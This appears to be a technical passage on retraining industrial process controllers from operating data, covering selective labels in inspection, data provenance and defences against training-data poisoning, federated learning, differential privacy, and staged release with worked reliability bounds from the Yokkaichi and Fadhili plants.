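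The reason for an intervention also affects whether it is useful for training. If an operator closes the tank's inlet because a colleague is working on the pipe, that action is not an example of how to regulate the level. A falling number of interventions also does not prove that the controller has improved. *Physical AI* cautions that failures may have risen at the same time, and in a factory the operators may have stopped watching closely.

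Collecting corrections need not disrupt work much. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator supervised robots that were learning three real tasks, and together they completed 98% of 1,009 attempts. *AutoIntervene* (2026) automatically returns control to the robot once the robot is back in a familiar state. On seven tasks, this method achieved a higher average success rate than recording more complete demonstrations, with about 74% less recorded time.

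### Learning only from successes

Gu and colleagues kept only attempts that a person had confirmed as successful, and acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias. Suppose a robot can push a part into place either hard, which works 60% of the time, or gently, which works 90% of the time. If it pushes hard in 80 of 100 attempts, the successes would be 48 hard pushes and 18 gentle ones, so 73% of the next version's training examples would show the worse method.

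Training only on the successes still helps a little. A controller retrained to copy them pushes hard 73% of the time instead of 80%, and its success rate rises from 66% to 68%. But the failures would have been direct evidence that gentle pushing is better.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a way to learn from failures without copying them. The method pooled records from up to 96 robots, and people labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. For each failure, the training program took about three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the attempt ended. It then searched the successful attempts for similar moments and trained more often on what the robots did in those moments.

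In a phone-packaging task, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers measured it in 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied any training data, so the controller is unlikely to have merely adapted to particular machines. The robots had first learned from human demonstrations and corrections. The method can find a better action only if some robot has already succeeded in a similar situation.

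### When inspectors check only the rejects

Many controllers learn from quality inspection results, which can leave out the defects that inspection missed. Suppose an inspection system examines 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective. It rejects 80 of the defective parts, misses the other 20 and rejects no good ones. If people recheck only the rejects, they confirm 80 defects and find no misses, because the missed defects are all among the accepted parts. The system appears to catch every defect when it catches only 80%.

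Retraining a controller on data it helped to produce can lead to the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a verified outcome. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because doctors order definitive tests mainly for patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work showing that it can distort both a model's training and the measurement of its accuracy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from health care, public policy, finance and wildlife conservation. The list, which is not meant to be complete, has none from manufacturing.

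Retraining can make the gap permanent. If the accepted parts enter the training data as good parts, 20 defective ones are mislabelled. If most of those have hairline cracks, the next version learns to accept hairline cracks. A welding controller scored by this inspector may then learn to weld faster, because the inspector doesn't lower its score for the cracks this causes. EU law requires developers of some high-risk systems to address such feedback loops.

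The remedy is to audit a random sample of the accepted parts. A 5% audit checks 496 of the 9,920 accepted parts and finds one missed defect on average. Each defect found represents about 20 missed defects in the whole batch. But the audit has a 36% chance of finding none, so a clean result from one batch is weak evidence that no defects were missed. Over ten batches, the audits would find about ten defects. The estimate would then be 200 missed defects, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 370, which corresponds to a detection rate between 68% and 89%.

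If the system scores each part, inspectors can find more defects with the same effort by checking mostly borderline parts. Suppose 1,000 of the accepted parts were close to being rejected, and these include 15 of the 20 missed defects. If the inspectors check 400 of these and 96 of the others, they will find about six defects instead of one. To estimate how many defects were missed in each group, they divide the number found by the share of the group they checked, which gives 6 / 0.4 = 15 for the borderline parts. They still need the sample of 96 because parts with a new kind of defect might score as clearly acceptable.

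Some audits are expensive because they destroy the part, and they can also be slow. *Smart Active Sampling to enhance Quality Assurance Efficiency* (2022) notes that destructive and metallurgical tests can't be done on the production line, and that the line may keep producing scrap until the results arrive. At ten parts a minute, a line makes another 2,400 parts during a four-hour wait.

### Reference cases and questions for operators

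If the number of rejects falls from 80 to 60 per batch, the process may have improved or the inspection system may be missing more defects. Testing each version of the system on a fixed reference set can distinguish the two. The set contains parts, or recorded process situations, with carefully checked labels, and no version trains on it. If the old version caught 160 of the set's 200 known defects and the new one catches 140, the inspection system has become worse.

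A reference set becomes outdated as materials and products change. It also becomes less useful if developers keep tuning the system to it, as do the test faults for a monitor. A site can add a new set every year and test on both the old and new sets for a while so that results remain comparable.

Engineers can ask an operator what to do in process states that are missing from the log. *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* (Lukina, 2023) proposes a monitor that reports violations to operators and adapts to their feedback by active learning, which means that the program selects the cases where a person's label would be most useful. For the tank, it could select the states where several networks' predictions of the next level differ most. The proposal is a short outline and contains no factory results.

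Operators have limited time, so a site might allow ten questions a shift. Since the networks can agree on a wrong answer, two of the ten could be about randomly chosen cases. Operators can also be wrong, especially about states they have never seen, so occasionally asking two of them the same question would show how consistent their answers are.

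## How are operating data protected on their way back to training?

Training on operating data can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with the data, as happened with the dryer and the inspection line. The data also pass through several computers, and often several companies, before training, and someone could change or copy them at each stop. Engineers therefore protect the data's integrity, which means that each record still matches what happened in the process, and their confidentiality, which means that only people who need a record can read it.

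### The path of a record

In one record from the tank, the level at 10:32 was 3.6 m, the controller proposed an inflow of 1.0 m³ per minute, the filter cut it to 0.7, and a minute later the level was 3.7 m. The table shows what happens to this record on its way to the next version of the controller.

| Stop | What could corrupt the record | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and control network | A drifting sensor, or an intruder who sends false readings | Current levels and flows |
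| Site database | An edit to old values, or a clock error that pairs the level with the wrong inflow | Years of production history |
| Labelling | A clogged-outlet period marked as normal | Operators' names and notes |
| Vendor or cloud service | An export that changes units or drops the proposed action | Everything in the export |
| Training set | Fault or attack records merged in as normal operation | Records from many sites at once |
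| Model store | A swapped or altered controller file | Whatever the controller learned about the process |

Many of these errors can occur without an attacker. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that collecting operating data in one place is risky, because an intruder who obtains the data can plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

### How much damage a few bad records can do

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) measured how data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, affects 11 anomaly detectors, using records from a water-treatment test facility. The detectors learn only from normal operation. The researchers added records from attack periods to the training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the original set, and then tested each detector on clean data. The table gives F1 scores, which fall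 with both false alarms and missed attacks.

| Detector | F1, clean training data | F1, worst test |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of readings | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local density of similar readings | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Distance to the nearest training readings | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal components | 0.81 | 0.77 |

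Adding one attack record to the training data for every hundred normal ones halved the first detector's score and cut the nearest-distance detector's from 0.85 to 0.34. The nearest-distance detector measures how far a reading is from the fifth-nearest reading in its training data, so a handful of similar attack records there can make further attacks of the same kind look normal. Principal components summarise all the records together, so the summary hardly changes when 1% of them are attacks. A site that can't be sure its records are free of attacks may therefore do better with a principal-components detector, even if it scores slightly lower on clean data.

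Ozbek and colleagues found that random noise added to the stored readings did little harm at the one strength they tested. They used a single data set and chose every alarm threshold using clean, labelled records. In a factory, the records used to set thresholds might come from the same faulty export, which could make the damage greater.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a 2026 review, cites an experiment in which artificial samples in the training data lowered a model's accuracy from 99.8% to 63.5%. Filtering the data raised it to 96.7%. The attacker had direct access to a central training set, so the figures show how much damage an intruder with that access can do, but not how often intruders gain it.

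These results concern detectors and classifiers. For controllers, the clearest result comes from *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026), which studies a controller that computes its actions directly from stored records, without a separate model of the process. The paper proves that no test of those records alone can be certain to detect poisoning.

For example, an inflow of 0.9 raises the level in the tank by 0.2 m in a minute because the base area is 2 m². With a base of 4 m², the same inflow would raise it by 0.1 m. If someone doubled every stored level change from the larger tank, the records would be identical to genuine ones from the smaller tank, and only a person who knew the tank's size could tell that they had been altered.

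Adding sensors doesn't solve this by itself. Two level sensors can outvote a false third because engineers know, from outside the data, that all three measure the same level. Shinohara and colleagues also prove that unprotected records contribute nothing to a controller that must work in the worst case.

The remedy starts from the stored data that the site has protected, for example by encryption and authentication. The controller runs on those records alone until its live inputs have varied enough. It then uses the live measurements to reconstruct the true values of the unprotected records, and runs on the full set from then on. The method worked on a simulated pendulum. It assumes a linear process, genuine live measurements, and protected sensors that are sufficient to determine the state of the process.

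### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record states where data came from and who has changed them since. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping this history in a signed ledger where people can add entries but can't alter old ones.

The ledger relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short code computed from a file. If someone changes the tank's level from 3.6 to 3.5 m, the file's hash no longer matches the original one. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or device that holds a secret key. Under the guidance, the source signs the original data, and anyone who revises them signs the revision and stores it as a new entry. The training program verifies the database before each run. The NSA advises stopping the run and auditing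 the whole database if the check fails.

The ledger also helps after a mistake. If a technician labelled the clogged-outlet period as normal, engineers can find the label, correct it and look up which controller versions learned from it. The lookup works only if the model store lists the training data for each version.

A valid signature proves that a record hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the record is true. A level sensor stuck at 2.0 m produces false readings with valid signatures. A signature also can't reveal changes made before signing, so a site should sign its data as close to the sensor as its equipment allows. Old sensors and controllers often can't sign anything, in which case the data can't be signed until they reach the site database.

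Much of the guidance deals with data collected from the web. According to the NSA, poisoning some of these data sets can cost as little as 60 dollars. A factory's own logs don't have that weakness, but a pretrained model bought from a vendor might have it. The agencies advise buyers to ask the vendor to certify that it knows of no compromised data in the training set.

### Quarantine and independent checks

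Because signatures can't show whether a reading is true, new records should first go into quarantine, a separate store that the training program can't read. There, engineers compare them with other evidence. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) concludes from decades of work on faulty measurements that correcting a channel requires evidence from outside it.

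For the tank, the mass balance is such evidence. The record from 10:32 gives

2 × (3.7 − 3.6) − (0.7 − 0.5) = 0,

so it passes. If someone had changed the second level to 3.65 m, the result would be −0.1 and the record would stay in quarantine. But if they had also changed the inflow to 0.6, the balance would be zero again. To catch a consistent set of edits, engineers need a measurement from somewhere else, such as the inlet pump's power use from the site's electricity meter.

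A simple physical check can work on real equipment. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) reports a test on a water rig, where the researchers partly closed a valve to imitate a clogged pipe. Their program tracked the volume of water across 20 sensor readings. It recognised every severe clog, but rated some normal and mildly clogged runs as worse than they were. In a quarantine, that kind of error would keep a few good records out of training.

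Without physical equations, a learned detector can look for broken correlations between sensors. The survey *Machine Learning-Based Security Solutions for IoT Networks* describes autoencoders that detect falsified industrial readings this way. However, the detector also needs clean training data, and autoencoders were among the models that lost accuracy in the water-treatment tests.

Operators' written comments can also help to sort records. *Text-Informed Training Data Filtering for Enhanced Virtual Flow Meter Performance* (2026) uses them to filter training data for a model that estimates the flow from wells, and tests the filters on simulated data. It notes that researchers have seldom studied how much such filtering improves the model, so a site should train one model with its filter and one without, and compare them.

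The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in data are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones poisoning. This is a weak guide in a factory. Recalibrating a transmitter causes an abrupt change, and so does a switch of units, which the guidance itself lists as a cause of drift. An intruder can also work slowly. If an intruder raises the stored levels by a further 0.01 m each week, no weekly comparison will stand out, but after a year the records will be half a metre too high. Engineers should therefore compare new data with a fixed reference period as well as with the previous week's data.

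The quarantine can last until the next calibration visit. If technicians check the level sensor every 30 days, for example, a record can wait until the next check confirms that the sensor is accurate. But some of the data the controller learns from will then always be at least a few weeks old, which matters more in a process that changes quickly.

### A test set outside the data path

Poisoned data may still get through, so engineers test the retrained controller on records that never passed through the usual data path. They can use the reference cases for inspection systems if the site signs them, stores them separately and lets very few people change them. If the water-treatment researchers had drawn their test data from the contaminated pool, a detector that had learned to accept an attack might have scored well for accepting it.

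Even a clean test set checks the controller only in the situations it includes. *DBST-FL*, a paper on shared training in industry, describes backdoor attacks, in which a model performs normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A controller with a backdoor could pass every test if the test set doesn't contain the trigger. The safety filter and the interlock therefore have to stay in place after a successful test, because they don't depend on what the controller learned.

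### Combining updates from several factories

Ten factories with similar tanks could train a better controller together than any of them alone. But competition, data rules and intellectual property usually keep them from pooling raw records, as *Privacy-Preserving and Poisoning-Robust Federated Learning for Industrial IoT* explains. In federated learning, the records stay at each site. Each site trains the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model's weights, called an update, to a central server. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, give the usual way of combining them:

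new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K

Here Δ₁ to Δ_K are the updates from K sites, and each w is that site's share of all the training records.

This is a weighted mean, so a single site can shift it by any amount. Suppose ten sites have equally many records, and for one weight in the network, nine send an update of 1.0 and one sends 50. The mean is (9 × 1.0 + 50) / 10 = 5.9, a poor fit for every site. The median, the middle value in the sorted list, is 1.0.

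Methods that limit the influence of outliers in this way are called robust aggregation. Another is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest updates and averages the rest, and it also gives 1.0. Honest sites rarely agree so exactly. If the nine updates run from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, their median is 1.0, and a tenth site that sends 50 raises it to 1.05. Sending 1.4, which looks ordinary, would have the same effect. The median limits the damage but does not identify the site that caused it.

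The median also discards updates from a site that reports a rare but real condition. The tenth factory may be the only one whose liquid thickens in winter, so its controller needs a much larger change, but the shared controller never learns about thick liquid. The survey *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* notes that natural differences between participants' data can resemble manipulation, and *DBST-FL* says that the median and similar rules tolerate faults only when participants' data are alike.

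An outlying update is therefore a reason to investigate. The server's operator can ask the tenth factory to check its records against the mass balance and a second sensor. If the condition is real, the factory can keep a locally adjusted version of the controller, or the group can train separate versions for thin and thick liquids.

Robust aggregation is not yet standard. Of the 14 federated-learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compare, 11 list no defence against poisoning. They also argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat. If a server picks 10 of 100 participants at random in each round, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of controlling four or more of those picked. In their tests under more realistic conditions, several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or visibly damaged the model.

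That reassurance applies to the large networks of phones and small devices that the study examined. A group of ten factories would probably use all ten updates in every round, so one compromised site would supply 10% of the updates each time. The published results for industry are mixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* cites a defended system that was still 88.9% accurate when a fifth of its participants were malicious, which may be good enough for an alarm but is poor for a controller.

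### What process data and models reveal

An outsider can learn a lot from ordinary measurements. The tank's average flow of 0.5 m³ a minute gives an output of 720 m³ a day, and gaps in the record show when the line stopped. In a reactor, the sequence of temperatures, pressures and feed rates reveals most of the recipe.

CISA and its partner agencies single out two kinds of data for protection. The first is network diagrams, safety information and control logic, which stay valuable to an attacker for years. The second is process measurements, which used to lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain their patterns for much longer. For example, a controller trained on a reactor outputs suitable setpoints for each product. A competitor with a copy could request the setpoints for one product after another and reconstruct much of the recipe without seeing the operating data.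 The controller file therefore needs the same protection as the data it was trained on.

Leaks often have ordinary causes. According to Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, 13% of the organisations in a 2025 IBM study reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. One in five reported a breach linked to AI tools that employees used without approval. These figures cover whole companies, and the article gives none for control systems.

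Federated learning keeps the raw log at the factory, but the model updates sent to the server still carry information about it. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), an attacker guessed whether particular images were in a participant's training data and was right up to 86.3% of the time in one test, even though the server combined the updates by taking their median. A factory needs a further safeguard if the presence of a record in its training data is itself sensitive.

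### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the result of training. A training program M has this property, with a privacy level ε, if for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

With an ε of 0.1, changing one record makes any result at most 1.11 times as likely, so someone who sees the result can learn very little about that record. With an ε of 1, the limit rises to about 2.7 times. Programs enforce these limits by capping each record's influence and adding random noise.

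The noise makes the shared data less accurate. Suppose a site wants to share the average temperature of 100 batches, and each batch's temperature is always between 150 and 200 °C. Changing one batch moves the average by at most 0.5 °C. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 times this amount, divided by ε.

| Number of batches | Typical error, ε = 1 | Typical error, ε = 0.1 |
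|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 °C | 7 °C |
| 10,000 | 0.007 °C | 0.07 °C |

An error of 7 °C would make the average useless for most reactors. With 10,000 batches, the protection adds almost no error to the average, but a site that makes two batches a day needs nearly 14 years to collect that many.

Differential privacy protects an unusual batch or a single person, but it doesn't hide what all the records have in common. If every batch runs at 180 °C, the shared average will be close to 180 °C, and that temperature may be the secret. To keep a recipe secret, a company has to restrict who can obtain the model.

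A group of factories can apply the definition to whole sites instead of records. If the server limits each update to between 0 and 2, replacing one of ten sites changes the mean by at most 0.2, and an ε of 1 requires noise of about 0.28 on an update whose correct value is 1.0. This is a heavy loss of accuracy, and it results from having so few sites. The limit also helps by cutting the update of 50 to 2, so the mean before noise is 1.1 instead of 5.9.

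### Getting data out without letting others in

It is safest if the vendor never connects to the control network. CISA and its partner agencies recommend that the site push data out, and that no AI system have persistent access to the control network. They suggest sending data to business networks by one-way transfer through an audited buffer. The tank's site would copy selected records to the buffer, log what left and when, and let the vendor collect the records there. The buffer is also a convenient place for the quarantine.

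The agencies prefer that a site send only the features or summaries that training requires, but fault diagnosis needs raw readings, timestamps and software versions. A site can meet both needs by keeping the full log on site and exporting a reduced copy. If the outward link is strictly one-way, the retrained controller has to return by another route, and the site should check its signature on arrival.

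Contracts can protect operating data where technology can't. The December 2025 guidance advises operators to agree a data-use policy with each vendor, covering where the data are stored, how they are transferred and how the vendor encrypts them. Operators may also refuse to let a vendor train on their data, and should ask whether the product can run on site without a permanent connection to the vendor's cloud. A foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders about the data. These points are best settled before the first export, because deleting the files later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on what operators write into their contracts.

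### Data about workers

A log good enough for diagnosis records who overrode the controller and when, and cameras around a robot record even more. A manager could use the log entries to work out how fast each operator responds to alarms, who takes long breaks and who makes mistakes at night.

Training rarely requires operators' names. The two-armed robot experiment used labels showing whether a person or the robot had chosen an action, but didn't use the person's name. A site can replace names with random codes before the records leave, and keep the key linking codes to names with someone outside production management. Names in written comments also need replacing, since operators often mention colleagues.

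Codes alone may not hide operators' identities, because if one operator works each shift, anyone with the roster can match the times to a name. The site can export the minutes since the start of each episode instead of the date and hour, which preserves the order and spacing that training depends on. It should also keep names out of the append-only ledger, because it could not delete them later.

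Differential privacy has to cover all of an operator's records together. An operator who intervenes 300 times has 300 records in the data. If the program protects each record with an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for the operator as a whole is only an ε of 30. Including that operator's data could then change the probability of a training result by a factor of about 10 trillion, which is too weak a limit to protect anyone. The program has to cap each person's influence, but with a crew of eight, the noise this requires would hide most of what the controller could learn from their corrections. For small crews, removing identities and restricting access is more practical. Operators who suspect that the log is used to grade them may also hesitate to step in or to write honest comments, and the next controller would then learn from worse data.

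## When is a changed controller fit to return to service?

After repairing or retraining a controller, engineers have test results for the new version but no experience of running it on the process. They can gain that experience in stages, allowing slightly more risk to the process at each one. An unchanged controller may also need a staged return if the process has changed. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, call for a model update whenever a site changes its equipment or operating procedures.

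### Seven stages and their criteria

In *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race*, an opinion article for automation engineers, Foster (2026) argues that industrial AI models need version control, tests on known data, staged releases and a way back to a validated version. The table applies these requirements to the tank, supposing that engineers have retrained its controller to fill more gently above 3.5 m. The figures are examples, and a site would set its own.

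| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on logged data | Engineers have written down what the change should do | Actions differ below 3.5 m, where the change should have no effect |
| Simulator | Engineers can explain every difference in the replay | The level passes 3.8 m in any run |
| Hardware test | 3,000 varied runs have stayed within limits | An action arrives late, or the fallback fails to take over |
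| Shadow mode | Rollback has worked on the control computer | Inputs leave the range of the training data |
| Operator-approved actions | Two weeks have passed without an unexplained action | An operator rejects an action as unsafe |
| Limited closed-loop use | Operators have approved 1,000 actions, and the interlock has passed a test | The interlock trips, or the fallback takes over twice in a week |
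| Full use | 35 days have passed without a stop | The interlock trips, or a monitor alarm is still unexplained after a day |

After a stop, engineers look for the cause. If they change the controller, the new version goes back to the replay. In its guidelines, the Liaison Council asks developers to record before a test how many errors they will tolerate, because a team that has worked on a controller for months may be tempted to excuse a bad result. The Council also suggests that quality assessors may need to be independent of the developers.

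Not every change needs all seven stages. A corrected unit conversion might need only a replay, a hardware test and a few days in shadow mode, while a retrained network should go through the whole sequence. EU law has its own criteria for when a change is substantial.

### Tests away from the process

At a thousand steps a second, a program can replay a year of the tank's one-minute records in under nine minutes. Replay reveals wrong units, missing inputs and unintended changes. The automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used past operating data in this way to check a controller for a distillation column, looking at whether its control was stable and what it did at times when problems had occurred (Yokogawa, 2022).

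In an example published by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, the controller was trained on data from a simulator and tested on data from the past year of real operation. This separation is useful because an error in the simulator can't affect both datasets. But replaying recorded data is reliable for only one step at a time, so it reveals little about how a new version of the controller behaves over an hour.

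A simulator can follow the effects of an action for hours and include conditions too dangerous to create on purpose. For the tank, engineers would vary the outflow from 0.4 to 0.5 m³ per minute, freeze the level sensor and start some runs with the tank nearly full. As with regression tests, 3,000 random runs would probably reveal a defect that affects one run in 1,000. But the runs can't show how the controller handles a clogged outlet unless someone has included one. The Darmstadt controller did worse on the real heating network than in simulation, even though the simulator was calibrated.

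In a hardware test, the controller runs on the computer it will use in service, connected to a simulated process or a small physical rig. Engineers can unplug the network cable, restart the computer in the middle of a run and time how long it takes to reinstall the old version. These tests reveal late outputs and failed handovers that wouldn't show up in a simulation on an office computer. In 2019, Yokogawa tried its learning algorithm on a training rig with three connected water tanks and devices that randomly disturbed the flow. A rig like this has real pumps and sensor noise, but water flowing between tanks behaves differently from a boiling mixture of hydrocarbons.

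### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, with the new version's outputs disconnected, engineers can check whether every input arrives on time and in the right units. They can also measure how often the new version disagrees with the old one, how many false alarms its monitor raises, and how often the process leaves the conditions covered in training. In another of the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's examples, the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks required their controller to report when it was outside those conditions, in an "unknown field".

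Shadow mode never shows how the process responds to the new actions. Suppose retraining has made the tank's controller much too sensitive, so that its rule is now

inflow = 0.5 + 5 × (target − level)

where the old version multiplied the difference by 0.4. While the old version runs the tank, the level stays within 1 cm of the target. The new version therefore proposes inflows between 0.45 and 0.55, and the two never differ by more than 0.046 m³ per minute. Engineers who compare them would probably see nothing alarming.

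When the new version takes over, a level 1 cm too low leads to an inflow of 0.55, which raises the level by 2.5 cm in a minute, to 1.5 cm too high. A minute later, the level is 2.25 cm too low. After about six minutes, the valve starts to swing between fully open and fully shut every minute, and the level moves up and down by 25 cm.

An accurate simulator would have revealed this. But if its developers had entered the tank's base area as 4 m² instead of 2 m², each simulated error would have been a quarter the size of the one before, and the level would have settled quickly. The controller would then have passed its tests in both the simulator and shadow mode.

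The length of the trial also matters, because a two-week trial in May will include no frost and perhaps no product change. If a site can't wait for winter, its engineers can replay last winter's records and run the controller under tighter limits during its first winter in service.

### Operator approval, limited use and rollback

When operators review each proposed action and enter the ones they accept, engineers see for the first time how the process responds to the new version. But operators reject actions that look strange to them, so those actions remain untested until the controller acts alone. The log should therefore include every rejected action and the reason. This stage suits a column whose valves need a new setting every 15 minutes, but not a robot arm, which moves too often for anyone to approve each movement.

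Limited closed-loop use lets the controller act without approval, but only within a narrow range, during certain hours or on part of the equipment. Foster recommends canary deployment, in which a new model runs on a small part of the real system before a wider release. The Chinese data centre began this way, with four cooling units per room. A factory with a single distillation column can't divide it up, but it can restrict the valves' range and run the new version only on day shifts.

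If engineers restrict the oversensitive controller to inflows between 0.4 and 0.6, the level swings by only 5 cm, and they can see the fault within minutes without endangering the tank. But they can't see how the controller fills a nearly empty tank, because that takes inflows above 0.6. They should widen the range in steps and watch each step long enough to see the operations it newly allows.

Rare failures in full use show up only over time. To measure an energy saving, a site can alternate weekly between the old and new versions of the controller, which spreads changes in weather and feed over both.

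Rollback has to be possible at every stage, including after full release. The site practises restoring the old version and gives someone on every shift the authority to do so. Restoring it takes time, so the automatic fallback has to act first. If technicians have fitted a larger inlet valve since the old version last ran, that version might overfill the tank, and switching to conventional control is safer.

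### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The controller that Yokogawa and JSR tested now belongs to ENEOS Materials and has the longest service record described here. It runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It has to keep the liquid level steady and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Conventional control could not balance these aims when the weather changed, so operators used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

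Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, about the project, which began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. The team chose this column because it did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. If they found the controller's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they trained it further.

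For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500. The published accounts don't include the number that operators rejected. That number would help other sites judge how much this stage contributed.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller set the valves itself for 840 hours. Fixed rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed on, and operators could return to ordinary DCS control at any time. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no product outside its specification.

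Staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall that operators phoned several times during these 35 days to ask if they could stop the controller. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had entered its recommendations for six months but were apparently still not comfortable watching it act alone.

The same case study reports that a revised, more stable version started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa (2023) lists as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. The two accounts may refer to different changes. If there was a new version, the 840 hours are evidence about the earlier one.

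Over the following year, the controller coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and with daily changes in the feed. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Staff interviewed by Yokogawa said it kept the level within 5% of the target and that they hoped to reach 2% with a new model. They planned to return to the existing model if the new one didn't work. By 2026, according to Sakura, the controller had been in operation for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model.

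ENEOS Materials, which operates the column, and Yokogawa, which sells the technology, both report a steam saving of 40%. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, this is 40% of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be only part of what the column uses. If a quarter of the column's steam had gone to maintaining the level, the saving would be 10% of the total. All the figures come from these two companies, and Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage.

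### Several controllers at the Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers work together on the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out.

Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator, connected them to the existing distributed control system and its safety functions, and introduced them in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes simulator tests with a wide range of disturbances, followed by release to one section of the unit at a time.

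With several controllers, the order of release matters because each one changes the conditions for the others. If one reduces the amine flow, the one controlling the steam has less solution to heat. Two controllers that each work well alone might keep correcting for each other's actions. When engineers add controllers one at a time, they can more easily trace a new problem to the latest addition. If they later retrain one controller, they should test the whole group again.

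Initial results showed 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa published these figures in October 2025, before finishing its detailed evaluation, and did not give the running hours or the comparison period. Engineer Live repeats the results without an independent measurement. The controllers learned from a simulator, so they could have learned its errors, even though Engineer Live describes the algorithm as needing no predefined model of the process.

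### What failure-free hours prove

A member of the Yokkaichi production team told Yokogawa that the controller's reliability was "100%". No period without failures can prove that, but it does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

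λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3.0 / T

Four years contain about 35,000 hours, so the upper bound for the Yokkaichi record is 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound per hour | Average time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (35 days) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| 8,760 (1 year) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| 35,000 (4 years) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 months |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
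| 3,000,000 (342 years) | 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |

Four years without a failure can't rule out an average of one dangerous failure every 16 months. That rate is almost nine times the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing that a controller meets the limit takes about 34 years without a failure, or 54 years if one failure occurs.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, and the Yokkaichi controller doesn't have to meet SIL 1 because interlocks perform the safety functions. But its service record alone would not justify giving it those functions.

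The figure of 35,000 hours overstates the running time because the four years include shutdowns. With 30 days of downtime a year, the running time would be about 32,000 hours and the bound would be 9.3 × 10⁻⁵. The bound also depends on a constant failure rate, but valves wear and feeds change, so the fifth year may be riskier than the first four.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Sakura reported no problems related to the model, but the model may still have produced dangerous outputs. If a fixed limit cut a dangerous valve command to a safe one, the operators may have noticed nothing. In that case, the record describes the controller together with its limits, and would no longer apply if someone relaxed them. A site can learn more by counting the commands that its limits changed. For example, 35 such commands in 35,000 hours would be a rate of about one per 1,000 hours,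 with a 95% confidence interval from one per 1,400 hours to one per 700 hours.

Ten identical controllers would accumulate 300,000 hours in less than three and a half years. Adding their hours together assumes that they work under similar conditions and fail independently. A software error triggered by a particular date would stop all ten at once, even if the combined record had looked excellent for years.

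### How a new version weakens the record

Operating hours from before an update are evidence about the old version of the controller. Suppose the update changes the controller's actions only in states that occur about once a week. If the new actions don't lead the process into different states, the old record still applies to everything else, but it contains no evidence about the changed actions. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the new version could still be failing in those states up to 3 × 10⁻³ times per hour, which is the same bound as for a completely new controller.

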